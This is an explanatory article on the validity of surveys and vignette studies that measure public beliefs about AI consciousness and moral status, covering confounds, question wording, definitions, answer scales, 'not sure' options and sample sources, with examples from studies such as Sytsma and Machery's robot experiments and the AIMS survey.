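# How to measure what the public thinks about AI minds and moral status: the validity of surveys and vignette studies

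## What these studies ask and what an answer contains

Researchers usually use surveys and vignette studies to find out whether people think artificial intelligence (AI) systems are conscious and whether they think such systems matter morally. A vignette is a short written scenario whose details the researcher varies between respondents. Respondents read it and answer a few questions about the system in the story, usually on a numbered scale. Work in psychology, philosophy and AI policy then cites the averages as evidence of what the public thinks, but the quality of that evidence depends on how the averages were produced.

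Here is an invented item, typical of the kind:

> Iris is an AI system that answers customers' messages for a phone company. One evening a customer insults it for an hour. Iris replies that this hurts and asks him to stop.
>
> Did Iris feel pain? (1 = clearly no, 7 = clearly yes)

Suppose three people answer 2. Ruth is almost certain that machines cannot feel anything. Omar is open to the idea that software could feel, but a phone company's software being in pain strikes him as bizarre. He would have answered 4 if the story had been less peculiar. Jill is taking the survey for the fee and clicks without reading the story. She would have chosen 5 if she had read it.

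A simple model keeps these cases apart:

answer = conceptual judgement + surprise reaction + noise

The conceptual judgement is the part of an answer that comes from respondents applying their concept of consciousness or moral status to the case. The surprise reaction comes from finding the scenario or the sentence odd, unfamiliar or hard to explain. Noise is variation that doesn't reflect any stable view the respondent holds.

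| Respondent | Conceptual judgement | Surprise reaction | Noise | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Omar | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Jill | 5 | 0 | −3 | 2 |

The researcher sees only the last column, which averages 2. The average conceptual judgement is about 3.7, but the researcher cannot detect the difference from the recorded answers.

The model is only a rough accounting of what goes into an answer. For example, surprise cannot lower the answer of someone who would already have chosen 1, the bottom of the scale. Its list of ingredients is also incomplete. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious" can express, and several of them fit none of the three columns well. Some respondents may say yes because they think it is the expected answer, given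 how often the media describe chatbots in psychological language. Others may accept the claim as a basis for action, as a precaution, without judging it true. Treating such motives as noise would be a mistake, because they can push many people's answers in the same direction.

### The terms

Consciousness here means the capacity to have experiences that feel like something to the one who has them. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that are pleasant or unpleasant. Peters gives the example of seeing a white wall, which a person can do without enjoying or minding it.

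An entity has moral status, or is a moral patient, if it matters morally for its own sake. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) takes this definition from the philosophers Jaworska and Tannenbaum. Someone who slashes a painting may wrong its owner, but does not seem to wrong the painting. According to *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024), the standard account is that moral status depends on the capacity to suffer. Rival accounts tie it to intelligence or to usefulness to humans.

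Respondents may not hold the standard account, and many seem not to apply it strictly. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 Americans rate AI systems, animals, people and objects. ChatGPT scored level with a rock on the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. But every AI system scored above the rock on questions about how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how well it deserves to be treated. Questions about consciousness alone therefore don't measure moral status.

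An attribution is a respondent's statement that an entity has a mental state or moral status, whether or not the respondent believes it.

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its makers say it captures. Reliability is the degree to which it gives the same result when repeated. *The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, gives a strict definition of validity, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. If the attribute is the conceptual judgement, Ruth's 2 meets this standard, Omar's meets it in part, and Jill's does not.

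Reliability is easier to check, but it catches fewer problems. If the same question is asked again next week, Jill may click anything, so a repeat exposes her. Omar will probably still find the story bizarre and answer 2 again. Checking consistency between questions misses the same problem. Ladak and colleagues measured perceived experience with one item about pain and one about pleasure, and the two agreed almost perfectly. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who score high on one item score high on the others, was .97. But a person who finds talk of machine pain absurd will most likely find talk of machine pleasure absurd too, and that agreement also raises alpha.

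### What random assignment protects

Many of these studies are survey experiments. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of social scientists, defines these as experiments within a survey, in which researchers randomly assign each respondent a version of the survey. Suppose half the respondents read about an Iris that replies "this hurts" and the other half read about an Iris that replies with the refund policy. Random assignment puts people like Ruth, Omar and Jill in both groups in roughly equal numbers. If the groups' average answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the texts caused the difference.

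That is a real protection. It rules out, for instance, that science fiction fans all ended up in one group. But the texts differ in more than one respect, and the model shows where the trouble comes in:

difference in answers = difference in conceptual judgement + difference in surprise + difference in noise

Large groups shrink the last term towards zero only if noise shifts both averages by the same amount. Careless clicking may shift them by different amounts, even when it is equally common in both groups. Random assignment does not set the middle term to zero. For example, a complaint from customer-service software may be odder than a refund policy. Oddity is then a confound, which is something that varies along with the factor under study and could produce the result by itself.

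Surprise is only one candidate. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, worked out the general problem with an example from foreign policy. Tell people that a country is "a democracy" and they also become more inclined to place it in Europe. If they then oppose attacking it, either belief could be the reason. In symbols, let Z be the text a respondent gets, D the belief the researcher wants to change, B the respondent's background beliefs and Y the answer. Random assignment yields an unbiased estimate of

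E[Y(Z = 1) − Y(Z = 0)],

the average effect of the *text*. To draw conclusions about the effect of D, the researcher also needs B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every respondent, which is the condition that Dafoe and colleagues call information equivalence. Only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments in their review showed any awareness of the problem.

Readers of a vignette about an AI may infer traits that it doesn't describe. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) invented an artificial assistant called Corion. In one experiment, with 256 American adults in the final sample, one group read that Corion has moods and once "felt intense pleasure" at a cool breeze, and the other read that it senses and feels nothing. Ratings of Corion's sentience averaged 69 out of 100 in the first group and 6 in the second, as intended. But ratings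 of its *autonomy*, its capacity to govern itself, were also about 37 points higher in the first group, although the descriptions dealt only with sensing and feeling. Agreement that fairness applies to AIs was about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale. This experiment alone can't show whether that difference came from Corion's sentience or from the autonomy readers inferred, and the researchers went on to vary the two descriptions independently.

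### Errors that a larger sample leaves in place

Survey researchers divide error into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which is random. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework*, a textbook chapter, suggests imagining 1,000 repetitions of the same survey. Random error scatters the 1,000 results around their centre. Systematic error moves the centre. For an average over n independent respondents, the two combine as

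expected squared error = bias² + (variance of single answers) / n.

Only the second term, the random error, depends on n. Suppose individual answers to the Iris question have a standard deviation of 1.5. The random error in the average is then about 0.15 with 100 respondents and 0.015 with 10,000. If surprise lowers the average by 0.8, it does so in both studies, and the larger one gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

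This has happened in very large surveys on a question with a known answer. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared two surveys, each with more than 10,000 respondents, with official vaccination counts. In March 2021 they overestimated state-level uptake by 16 and 9 percentage points. That error came from who answered, whereas surprise is a problem with how the question affects respondents. Recruiting more people in the same way to answer the same question fixes neither problem. Surveys about AI minds can't be checked like this because there are no official counts to compare them with.

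Random error averages out only if individual errors are independent and centred on zero. Errors like Jill's are often not centred on zero. Random clicks on a scale from 1 to 7 average 4, so if attentive respondents average 2 and one respondent in ten clicks at random, the survey average will be 2.2, however many people take part. In an experiment where attentive readers would average 2 for one text and 5 for the other, the same rate of random clicking shrinks the gap from 3 points to 2.7.

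The proportion is realistic. In *More than just noise*, Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026) found that 126 of 1,112 Turkish students (about 11%) failed an item that told them which option to tick. The commentary *New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health* summarises work by Zorowitz, Niv and Bennett, who found that careless online workers appeared more anxious and depressed than others. This happened because most people's true scores lie near the bottom of those scales, and random answers land higher. Answers about AI consciousness often lie near the bottom too. When they do, careless clicking will inflate apparent belief in AI minds. If surprise deflates it, the two errors can partly cancel and leave an average that looks sensible only by chance.

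### The kinds of study in use

Opinion polls put the same questions to a broad sample. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports results from the AIMS survey of Americans' views on AI, morality and sentience. Respondents saw a definition of sentience at the start and again on each page where the word appeared. In 2023, they rated AIs, on average, 67.1 out of 100 for thinking analytically and 36.5 for having feelings. Poll results conflict on how many people attribute experiences to ChatGPT, with published figures ranging from a tenth to a majority.

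Vignette experiments, such as the one with Corion, trade the broad picture for a comparison between texts.

Sentence ratings are more indirect. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, whose work Reuter reviews in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, had people rate sentences about companies from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). "Acme Corporation regrets its recent decision" averaged 6.1 and "Acme Corporation feels regret" averaged 2.8. Knobe and Prinz took this as evidence that people grant companies states such as intentions but not feelings. Respondents don't have to answer a theoretical question about consciousness, but because they rate how odd a sentence sounds, it is hard to tell a belief about companies from a reaction to the wording.

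The last kind of measure is the mind perception scale. Most of these scales descend from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to a website completed 2,399 surveys, each comparing 13 characters, two at a time, on a single capacity or personal judgement. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Gray and colleagues averaged the ratings for each character and found two groups of capacities that rose and fell together across characters. *Experience* included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, while *agency* included self-control, planning, memory and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

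The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgements. People said it would be more painful to harm characters they rated higher on experience (r = 0.85, compared with 0.26 for agency). They said characters they rated higher on agency would deserve more punishment for causing a death (r = 0.82, compared with 0.22 for experience). Perceived experience thus goes with being seen as a moral patient, and perceived agency with being seen as a moral agent, someone who can do right or wrong.

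The two factors together accounted for 97% of the variance in averages for 13 characters. This is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging removes most of the individual disagreement, and because each survey covered only one capacity, so respondents never had to say which capacities belong together. Other researchers have since proposed models with one, three and five dimensions. The distinction between agency and experience is still worth keeping for AI, because people usually grant AI systems more agency than experience, and a question about whether a chatbot "has a mind" mixes the two.

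### Who uses the results

Measurement theorists disagree about whether validity belongs to a test or to a particular use of its scores. In surveys about AI minds, tying validity to the use is more practical, because the same rating of 2 out of 7 can be good evidence for one purpose and bad evidence for another.

Pollsters want to describe current public opinion. Omar's surprise does limited harm for this purpose, because his answer of 2 correctly reports what he would say if the subject came up today. Careless answers and unrepresentative samples do more harm. The typical respondent in Gray and colleagues' study was about 30, female, white and unmarried, with some college education. Such a sample may be tolerable for finding dimensions, but it would disqualify the study as a poll.

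People who try to anticipate policy disputes need answers that predict later attitudes. Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025), in *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, look to attitudes towards animals for clues about future debates over how to treat AI. The stakes depend on more than whether any AI system is conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) warns that if people extend political rights to AI systems, the law might forbid intrusive monitoring that keeps those systems safe. Omar's answer is unreliable for prediction because his surprise may fade once such systems are ordinary. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes studies in which people imagined Emma, a highly human-like AI. In some versions, they imagined having had regular contact with her for a year, or that she was a digital copy of a human brain. They credited her with at most as much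 sentience as an ant. A representative sample does not settle whether people who had actually lived alongside an Emma for a year would say the same.

Experimental philosophers survey laypeople to learn how they apply ordinary concepts. Reuter describes a study by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery in which laypeople read about a robot that either told colours apart or avoided harmful stimuli. On a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"), they agreed that the robot saw red (5.15) but denied that it felt pain (2.54). Philosophers class both as conscious experiences, so the gap suggests that laypeople do not share the philosophers' concept of consciousness. However, a similar gap could appear among people who do share that concept if a robot in pain merely sounds stranger to them than a robot that sees red.

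## Wording the question and choosing the answer scale

*Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (Sytsma and Machery, 2010) suggests that a survey about "consciousness" may ask people to apply a concept they don't have. Each respondent read one short story in which either Timmy, a normal undergraduate, or Jimmy, a simple robot that did not look human, had to find a red box among boxes of other colours and put it in front of a door. In one version, the agent moved the box as instructed. In the other, the box gave the agent an electric shock and the agent did not try to move it again. Respondents then answered "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?" (or the same question about Timmy) on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes").

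After exclusions, the sample consisted of 372 philosophers (people with a major or some graduate training in the subject, finished or under way) and 231 lay people. Their average answers were:

| | Human sees red | Human feels pain | Robot sees red | Robot feels pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 5.90 | 6.44 | 3.48 | 2.02 |
| Lay people | 5.98 | 6.15 | 5.15 | 2.54 |

Someone who thinks that both states are conscious experiences, and that a simple robot has no conscious experiences, should say the robot has neither state. The philosophers did say this, but lay people denied only that the robot felt pain. Sytsma and Machery based their conclusion about the two groups' concepts on this difference.

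Philosophers also rated the robot higher for seeing red than for feeling pain, but the gap was about 1.5 points, compared with 2.6 among lay people. Lay people's average rating for seeing red was above "not sure", while philosophers' was below it. The lay averages for the robot come from only 52 and 59 people, and their answers had standard deviations of nearly 2 on a seven-point scale, so many individuals disagreed with the average.

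Small wording choices caused trouble even in this simple design. Some respondents took "see red" to mean "be angry", and the researchers had to exclude them. Later versions of the story used a blue box.

In a follow-up study, students read about a human or a robot dealing with the smell of bananas, vomit or isoamyl acetate, a chemical that smells of bananas, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent smelled it. The human's average rating was almost the same for all three (5.62, 5.48 and 5.68). The robot averaged 4.1 for banana and vomit but 5.3 for the chemical. Sytsma and Machery argued that lay people care about valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. People like or dislike familiar smells, so they hesitate to say a robot smells them, but they have no feelings about an unfamiliar chemical. "Isoamyl acetate" may also just sound like something a sensor would detect.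 On either explanation, the name of the smell changed the robot's average rating by more than a point.

### Did lay people hear a different question?

The most common objection to the study is that "see" has two meanings. It can mean only registering something, as a supermarket door sees people coming, or it can also involve an experience, as when a person sees red. If lay people had the first meaning in mind and philosophers the second, the two groups answered different questions, and we can learn little about their concepts from the study. In *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, Wyrwa (2022) lists several philosophers who have raised this objection, including Bryce Huebner.

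Huebner's own experiments (2010) asked about belief, pain and emotion instead of seeing. He described a human or a robot with either a human brain or a computer processor, and asked respondents how far they agreed that the character held a given belief or felt pain. Belief ratings did not differ significantly between the four characters. For pain, the ordinary human scored higher than each of the other three. Respondents split almost evenly on the two mixed characters. For the human with a processor, 11 agreed that he felt pain, 8 disagreed and 6 neither agreed nor disagreed. For the robot with a human brain, the counts were 9, 7 and 7.

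These results make it harder to say that lay people don't use anything like the philosophers' distinction, since they attributed beliefs freely but were more selective about pain. Huebner argued, however, that ordinary people connect pain with emotion in a way the philosophical category fails to capture, and he did not conclude that they have the philosophers' concept. He also conceded that his worry about "see" might be misplaced. An ambiguous question should produce two clusters of answers, one for each meaning, and Sytsma had told him that the lay answers about seeing red did not. Any survey can easily run this check, but it only detects ambiguity when people within a group interpret the word differently. If nearly all lay people took "see" in the door's sense, their answers would also form a single cluster.

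Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that respondents had agreed that the robot "saw" the colour because the questionnaire gave them no other way to acknowledge that it had done something. To test this objection, they let people tick any of five statements, including "Jimmy detected green" and "Jimmy saw green". Only 28% ticked "saw". This supports the objection less strongly than it seems to, because something about the list put people off ticking "saw" even for a human. Sytsma pointed out in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that only 57% of respondents ticked it for Timmy, a sighted student who had just picked out the right box by its colour.

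Sytsma saw several possible culprits and removed them over four studies:

- The first study used a larger sample, restricted to lay people, and kept the original format. "Jimmy saw blue" got 42%.
- Next he repaired the grammar. The list had paired "saw green" and "detected green" with phrases such as "located the green box", and it is odd to talk of seeing a colour when the neighbouring statements are about boxes. With "saw the blue box", slightly more than half ticked it.
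- Moving "saw" to the top of the list, ahead of "detected", raised the figure again.
- In the last study he dropped "detected" altogether. A clear majority now said that the robot saw the box.

Each step on its own is weak evidence. The rise from 28% to 42%, for example, could easily be chance. The objectors could also complain that the last step removed "detected", the word they wanted respondents to have. But respondents could still choose "identified" and "located", and "saw" had already reached a majority while "detected" was on the list. Sytsma has the stronger argument. For survey design, though, the size of the swing matters more than which side is right. Agreement rose from about a quarter to well over half, although nothing about the robot's behaviour changed except the colour of the box.

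The human version of the story exposed the problem. A survey about chatbots can easily include the same check by asking the same question about an ordinary person. If only 57% agree that the person has the state, 57% is roughly the ceiling, and researchers should compare the chatbot's figure with that instead of with 100%.

Sytsma and Machery also responded to the objection that their respondents had answered without thinking. In one study they gave people puzzles that are easier to get right on second thought, and in another they printed the story in hard-to-read type, which tends to slow readers down. Most people still said that the robot saw blue.

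### Do lay people have the concept at all?

*No Problem* (Sytsma and Ozdemir, 2019), a cross-cultural extension of the robot study, added versions with a more philosophical word than "see". They asked whether the agent was "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain". Wyrwa reports that the pattern stayed the same, with lay people tending to accept that the robot experienced red and to deny that it experienced pain.

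The philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks the concept of consciousness is widespread, replied that people may lack one general concept but still have several separate ones, such as concepts of how pain feels and how red looks. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help a pollster who wants to cover all of them with one question.

Wyrwa's own objection goes further and counts against both sides. Seeing red and feeling pain have much in common besides being conscious. Both are automatic, carry information about the body or its surroundings, and may matter for survival. An experiment with only these two states can't show which of the shared features respondents noticed or ignored. A proper test would cover every kind of state that philosophers call conscious, including emotions, mental images, thoughts and the sense of self, as well as mental states they regard as unconscious. Wyrwa reviewed 16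 papers and found that none came close to this range, and none asked about thoughts or the sense of self. He therefore regards it as an open question whether lay people have the concept.

That seems right about the general concept. But the studies do support the narrower conclusion that lay people's answers about one conscious state are a poor guide to their answers about another. This matters for survey design because "Does it see?" and "Does it hurt?" can't substitute for each other or for "Is it conscious?"

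Sytsma later replaced the valence explanation with the view that lay people treat colours as belonging to objects and pains as belonging to bodies. On this account, people think a robot can see red because the red is there on the box, but cannot feel pain because there is no pain in its metal arm. Evidence about human pain fits this view. Reuter describes a study in which people read about badly injured soldiers who feel nothing until the battle is over. Seventy per cent said that during the battle the soldier has pain but does not feel it, whereas many philosophers would call unfelt pain a contradiction. Other studies suggest that lay views of pain vary with context, so the bodily account is probably incomplete.

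If people even partly base their judgments about pain on whether something has a body, pain is a bad choice for the only item in a survey about chatbots' feelings. A respondent may deny that a chatbot feels pain because it has no body to injure, but be open to the idea that it gets bored or lonely.

### The word "conscious"

A survey can avoid some of this by asking about consciousness directly. But Reuter argues that "consciousness" is not an everyday word. It occurs about 21,000 times in a large collection of American English texts, but roughly 13,000 of those uses come from academic articles and science blogs. Many of the others have to do with being awake, as when a boxer is knocked unconscious. In a database of tens of thousands of conversations between children and their caregivers, Reuter found only one child using such a term, while reading aloud a story about a sick rabbit, whereas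 children said "hurt" 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times.

A respondent who says that ChatGPT is conscious may mean that it is switched on and responsive. "Experience" can also be misunderstood. Sytsma and Machery note that in ordinary English it usually means a significant encounter with something, like meeting a bear in the woods, so looking at a red box hardly counts. Reuter considers "feeling" the most promising everyday word, but people don't normally use it for sights and sounds.

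Surveys can instead ask about consciousness without naming it. Peters distinguishes direct attributions, such as "ChatGPT is conscious", from indirect ones, such as "it cares", which commonly presuppose consciousness. Indirect items have the advantage of using words that respondents know. However, the robot study suggests that "it sees" presupposes consciousness for many philosophers but not for many lay people, so researchers can't add up indirect answers and call the total an attribution of consciousness.

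A set of plain questions about seeing, hurting, enjoying, worrying and so on is still the best option for learning how people think, and it produces a profile for each system. When one headline number is unavoidable, the survey needs to define the term it asks about.

### What a definition does

In *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Peressini (2014) told participants that human beings have an inner life and are therefore "experiencers", while thermostats, burglar alarms and bread machines are not. He concluded that ordinary people do have a conception of felt experience, though it differs from the philosophers'. According to Wyrwa, Sytsma objected that the study measures how people use a concept they have just learned.

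Giving respondents a definition is a serious flaw in a study of ordinary concepts, but it may be exactly right for a poll, because a figure is easier to interpret if everyone had the same property in mind. The examples in the definition are a greater danger. Peressini's three examples of things without experience are all machines. Respondents who are told that thermostats, alarms and bread machines have no inner life, and then have to judge a robot, have been given a strong hint that it has none either. A definition for an AI survey should take its negative examples from elsewhere (a rock, a planet) or leave them out.

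For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They told respondents that subjective experience means having one's own point of view on the world, and gave examples of both perceiving, such as seeing and hearing, and feeling, such as pleasure and pain. That definition works well for philosophers, but lay people in the robot study treated perceiving and feeling differently. A respondent who thinks of cameras and microphones while reading the definition has reason to give a higher answer than one who thinks of pain, and the answers don't show which one a respondent had in mind. The AIMS survey asks about *sentience*, which is narrower. The two surveys therefore measure beliefs about different properties, even when newspapers report both as beliefs about "conscious AI".

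Researchers can test how much a definition's emphasis matters in a given survey by giving a random half of the respondents a definition that stresses perception and the other half one that stresses pleasure and pain. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the effect of the emphasis.

What people already associate with a mind can also affect how they apply a definition. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether an AI system would need subjective experience to do various jobs as well as a human. Most of the public thought it would need experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Among AI researchers, no capability on the list got a majority. So if an item mentions "an AI therapist", some lay respondents will infer that the system must have experiences to do the job, and others that it can't really be doing the job. Either inference can override a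 definition given earlier in the survey.

### What people picture when they read "AI"

A survey question needs to name the kind of AI as carefully as the trait it asks about. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults that asked what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% thought of robots and science fiction (including films like *The Terminator*), 7% of images and videos, and 3% of search engines. If a question asks whether "AI" has feelings, some respondents will therefore be thinking of a chatbot, others of a robot and others of a search engine.

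Even the word "chatbot" means less to some people than to others. In the same survey, 51% of adults said they don't use chatbots, so their answers about ChatGPT have to come from news, films and other people's stories.

What respondents picture when they hear "AI" also changes over time, which complicates surveys that repeat their questions. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026. Keeping the wording fixed is the standard way to measure a trend, but if respondents pictured a film robot in 2021 and picture ChatGPT now, their answers are about different things. Researchers can reduce this problem by naming the system, or by asking respondents at the end what they had in mind and reporting the results separately for each answer.

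### Answering another question

Respondents also read the form of a question for hints about what the researcher wants to know. The philosopher Simon Cullen showed in 2010 how strong this effect can be. In one of several stories he gave to respondents, mostly high-school-aged visitors to an online quiz site, a brain injury makes a man always right about the temperature, although he doesn't know he has this ability. When the options were "knows" and "does not know", 57% chose "knows". When they were "really knows" and "only believes", 28% chose "really knows", because the word "really" implied a stricter standard.

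In *Socratic Questionnaires*, Hansen, Francis and Greening quote comments that Cullen collected from students. Some students gave the answer that philosophers expect, that a person in a certain story believes something but doesn't know it. They gave as their reason that "nobody can ever truly KNOW anything", which had nothing to do with the story. A researcher who saw only which answers they ticked would have counted them as agreeing with the philosophers.

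The same thing can easily happen with AI. "Is ChatGPT really conscious, or does it only imitate consciousness?" invites a stricter reading than "Is ChatGPT conscious?" Someone who answers no may mean that nobody can know whether anyone else is conscious. Under the simple model of an answer, that "no" is sincere, stable and considered, but it expresses a view about proof rather than about ChatGPT.

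The obvious way to find out whether people have misunderstood a question is to ask them what they meant. Hansen and colleagues presented philosophical stories to people in online chats, asked them to explain their answers and then gently challenged them. In the first experiment, 7 of 40 people changed an answer. One man had said that a quiz contestant needed 0 seconds of thought before she knew the answer to a question, because he was estimating how much time the show would allow her. Over three experiments, the chats produced no consistent difference in the results compared with an ordinary questionnaire, so there is little point in replacing a large survey with interviews. But holding about twenty conversations before the survey goes out is the easiest way to discover that people are misunderstanding a question, which statistical analysis afterwards cannot reveal.

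### One set of answers, four headlines

Suppose a hundred people estimate, from 0 to 100%, how likely it is that a certain chatbot is conscious. The question is well worded, and they all understand it.

| People | Answer | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | all 0 | 0 |
| 40 | average 10, all between 1 and 19 | 400 |
| 20 | average 35, all between 20 and 49 | 700 |
| 10 | average 75, all above 50 | 750 |

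The answers add up to 1,850, so the mean is 18.5. The median is near 10 if the second group's answers are spread fairly evenly. Seventy people gave an answer above zero, so a press release could accurately report that 70% attribute some chance of consciousness to the chatbot, or that 10% think it is more likely than not to be conscious.

Suppose the same people are then asked a question with the options "yes", "no" and "not sure". If those whose earlier answers were above 50 say yes, those below 20 say no and the rest say "not sure", the result is 10% yes, 20% not sure and 70% no. A researcher could therefore report either that 70% see some chance that the chatbot is conscious or that 70% say it isn't, even though nobody has changed their mind.

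The four summaries also differ in how much they shift when opinion changes. If the 40 people who average 10 became slightly more sceptical and all answered 0, the "some chance" figure would fall from 70% to 30%. The mean would fall only from 18.5 to 14.5, and the share who think consciousness more likely than not would stay at 10%. If instead the ten believers moved from 75 to 95, the mean would rise by two points and the other three summaries would stay the same. Researchers who choose a single summary after seeing the data can therefore report a large trend or none. They should fix the threshold in advance and publish the full distribution.

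### Why published figures differ

The real surveys differ about as much as the invented headlines. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 Americans and found that a majority were willing to attribute some possibility of consciousness to large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports a larger study modelled on theirs, in which 1,736 people in Poland rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. Of these, 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to it.

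In other surveys, such beliefs look like a minority view. In the AIMS survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, 18% of Americans thought in 2021 that sentient AI already existed. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) puts the figure at about one in five in 2023, and *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports 17% for the late 2024 wave. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the public's median estimate of the chance that AI systems had subjective experience was 5%.

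| Source | Sample | Asked about | Answer format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | 300, US | large language models | graded | majority: "some possibility" |
| *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* | 1,736, Poland | ChatGPT | 1 to 100 | 74%: "at least minimal" |
| Pauketat and colleagues | 1,099, US | any robot or AI | yes / no / not sure | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
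| Dreksler and colleagues | 825, US | AI systems | probability | median 5%, mean 16% |

The threshold explains most of this. On a scale from 1 to 100, only 1 means "none at all", so a person who picks 3 because it seems rash to rule anything out is counted as attributing at least minimal consciousness, just like a person who picks 90.

One can apply the same low threshold to the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, using only its published summary. The median answer was 5%, so at least half of the respondents gave AI systems some chance of having experiences in 2024. This is similar to Colombatto and Fleming's finding, so the low median and the "majority" headlines can describe much the same public. Fewer than a third of the respondents thought it at least as likely as not that AI systems had experiences. If a third had answered 50% or more, they alone would have brought the mean to at least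 16.7%, but the reported mean was 16.3%.

The mean is higher than the median here because a minority gave high answers. The gap is even clearer among the AI researchers, whose median was 1% and mean was over 12%. Careless answers also inflate the mean more easily than the median when true opinions lie near the bottom of the scale.

#### What a number on the scale means

The Polish and American scales look alike, but Dreksler and colleagues asked for a probability, while the Polish respondents rated a capacity. A rating of 20 out of 100 might mean "there is a one in five chance that ChatGPT is conscious", "it is certainly conscious, but only faintly", or just "rather low". The first is close to a denial, while the second is a confident attribution. A researcher who cares about both likelihood and degree needs to ask two questions: how likely the system is to have any experience at all, and,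 if it does, how rich that experience is compared with a human's.

A graded scale may also create some of the hesitation it measures. Cullen asked people whether, two thousand years ago, anyone *knew* that the Earth was flat. Given two options, 86% chose "no, they did not know", but only 34% chose that end of a seven-point scale between the same two answers. He suggested that people take a scale as a sign that the question must be complicated, and look for the complication. If a hundred-point scale has the same effect on questions about ChatGPT, some of the 74% would have answered "no" to a yes-or-no question.

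The numbers printed beside the scale also affect people's answers. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz asked people how successful they had been in life, on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". 34% placed themselves below the middle when the points were numbered from 0 to 10, but only 13% did when they were numbered from −5 to +5. People apparently took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of successes when it was labeled 0, and outright failure when it was labeled −5. For consciousness, 0 is the better label because the bottom of the scale should mean absence.

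#### "Not sure"

In the 2024 AIMS survey, 38% of respondents were not sure whether sentient AI exists. How researchers count these respondents affects the result more than the change in public opinion between 2021 and 2024 did. Among all respondents, 17% believed that sentient AI exists. Excluding those who were unsure raises the figure to 27%. Adding the unsure to those who said yes gives 55%, a majority, and this figure is the closest match to "some possibility".

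If a survey has no "not sure" option, uncertain people have to choose another point on the scale, and the researcher has to guess which one. Dreksler and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked part of their sample to name the year by which AI with subjective experience would be 10%, 50% or 90% likely. Respondents could not answer "never", and the researchers warn that this may have made the forecasts earlier and less reliable.

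Labelling the midpoint "not sure", as in the robot study, causes a different problem, because an average near the midpoint can make divided respondents look unsure. When Sytsma and Machery asked lay people whether the robot smelled banana, the average was 3.89, close to "not sure", but the standard deviation was 2.42. An even spread over all seven points would have given 2, so the answers must have piled up towards both ends, and few of these respondents can have been unsure. A separate "don't know" box beside the scale distinguishes doubt from a middling judgement, and a chart of all the answers shows whether many people answered near the average.

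#### Samples, systems and dates

Sample size explains little of the spread. With 300 respondents, chance moves a percentage by about 6 points in either direction, far too little to turn a fifth into a majority. Nationality can't be the main reason either, since the Polish study's result closely matches that of the American study it followed up.

The source of the sample matters. In November and December 2024, Pauketat and colleagues asked two groups the AIMS questions. One was a nationally representative sample recruited mainly through the polling company Ipsos. The other was 1,510 Americans recruited through the "representative sample" setting on Prolific, a website that supplies paid respondents for much of academic psychology.

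| Does sentient AI exist? | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| Prolific | 11% | 64% | 25% |

In the Prolific group, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, against 29% of the Ipsos group. The Prolific group also scored about 5 points lower out of 100 on the survey's general measure of how much mind people see in AI. Greater familiarity doesn't explain the lower scores, because people with more exposure to AI scored *higher*, so giving less weight to heavy users would not correct a Prolific sample. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI did not account for the gap, and taken together they predicted that the Prolific group would score higher. Something else distinguishes people who take surveys on Prolific, and nobody has measured it yet. Until someone does, researchers who want to report what share of the public holds a belief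 about AI minds should pay for a proper national sample.

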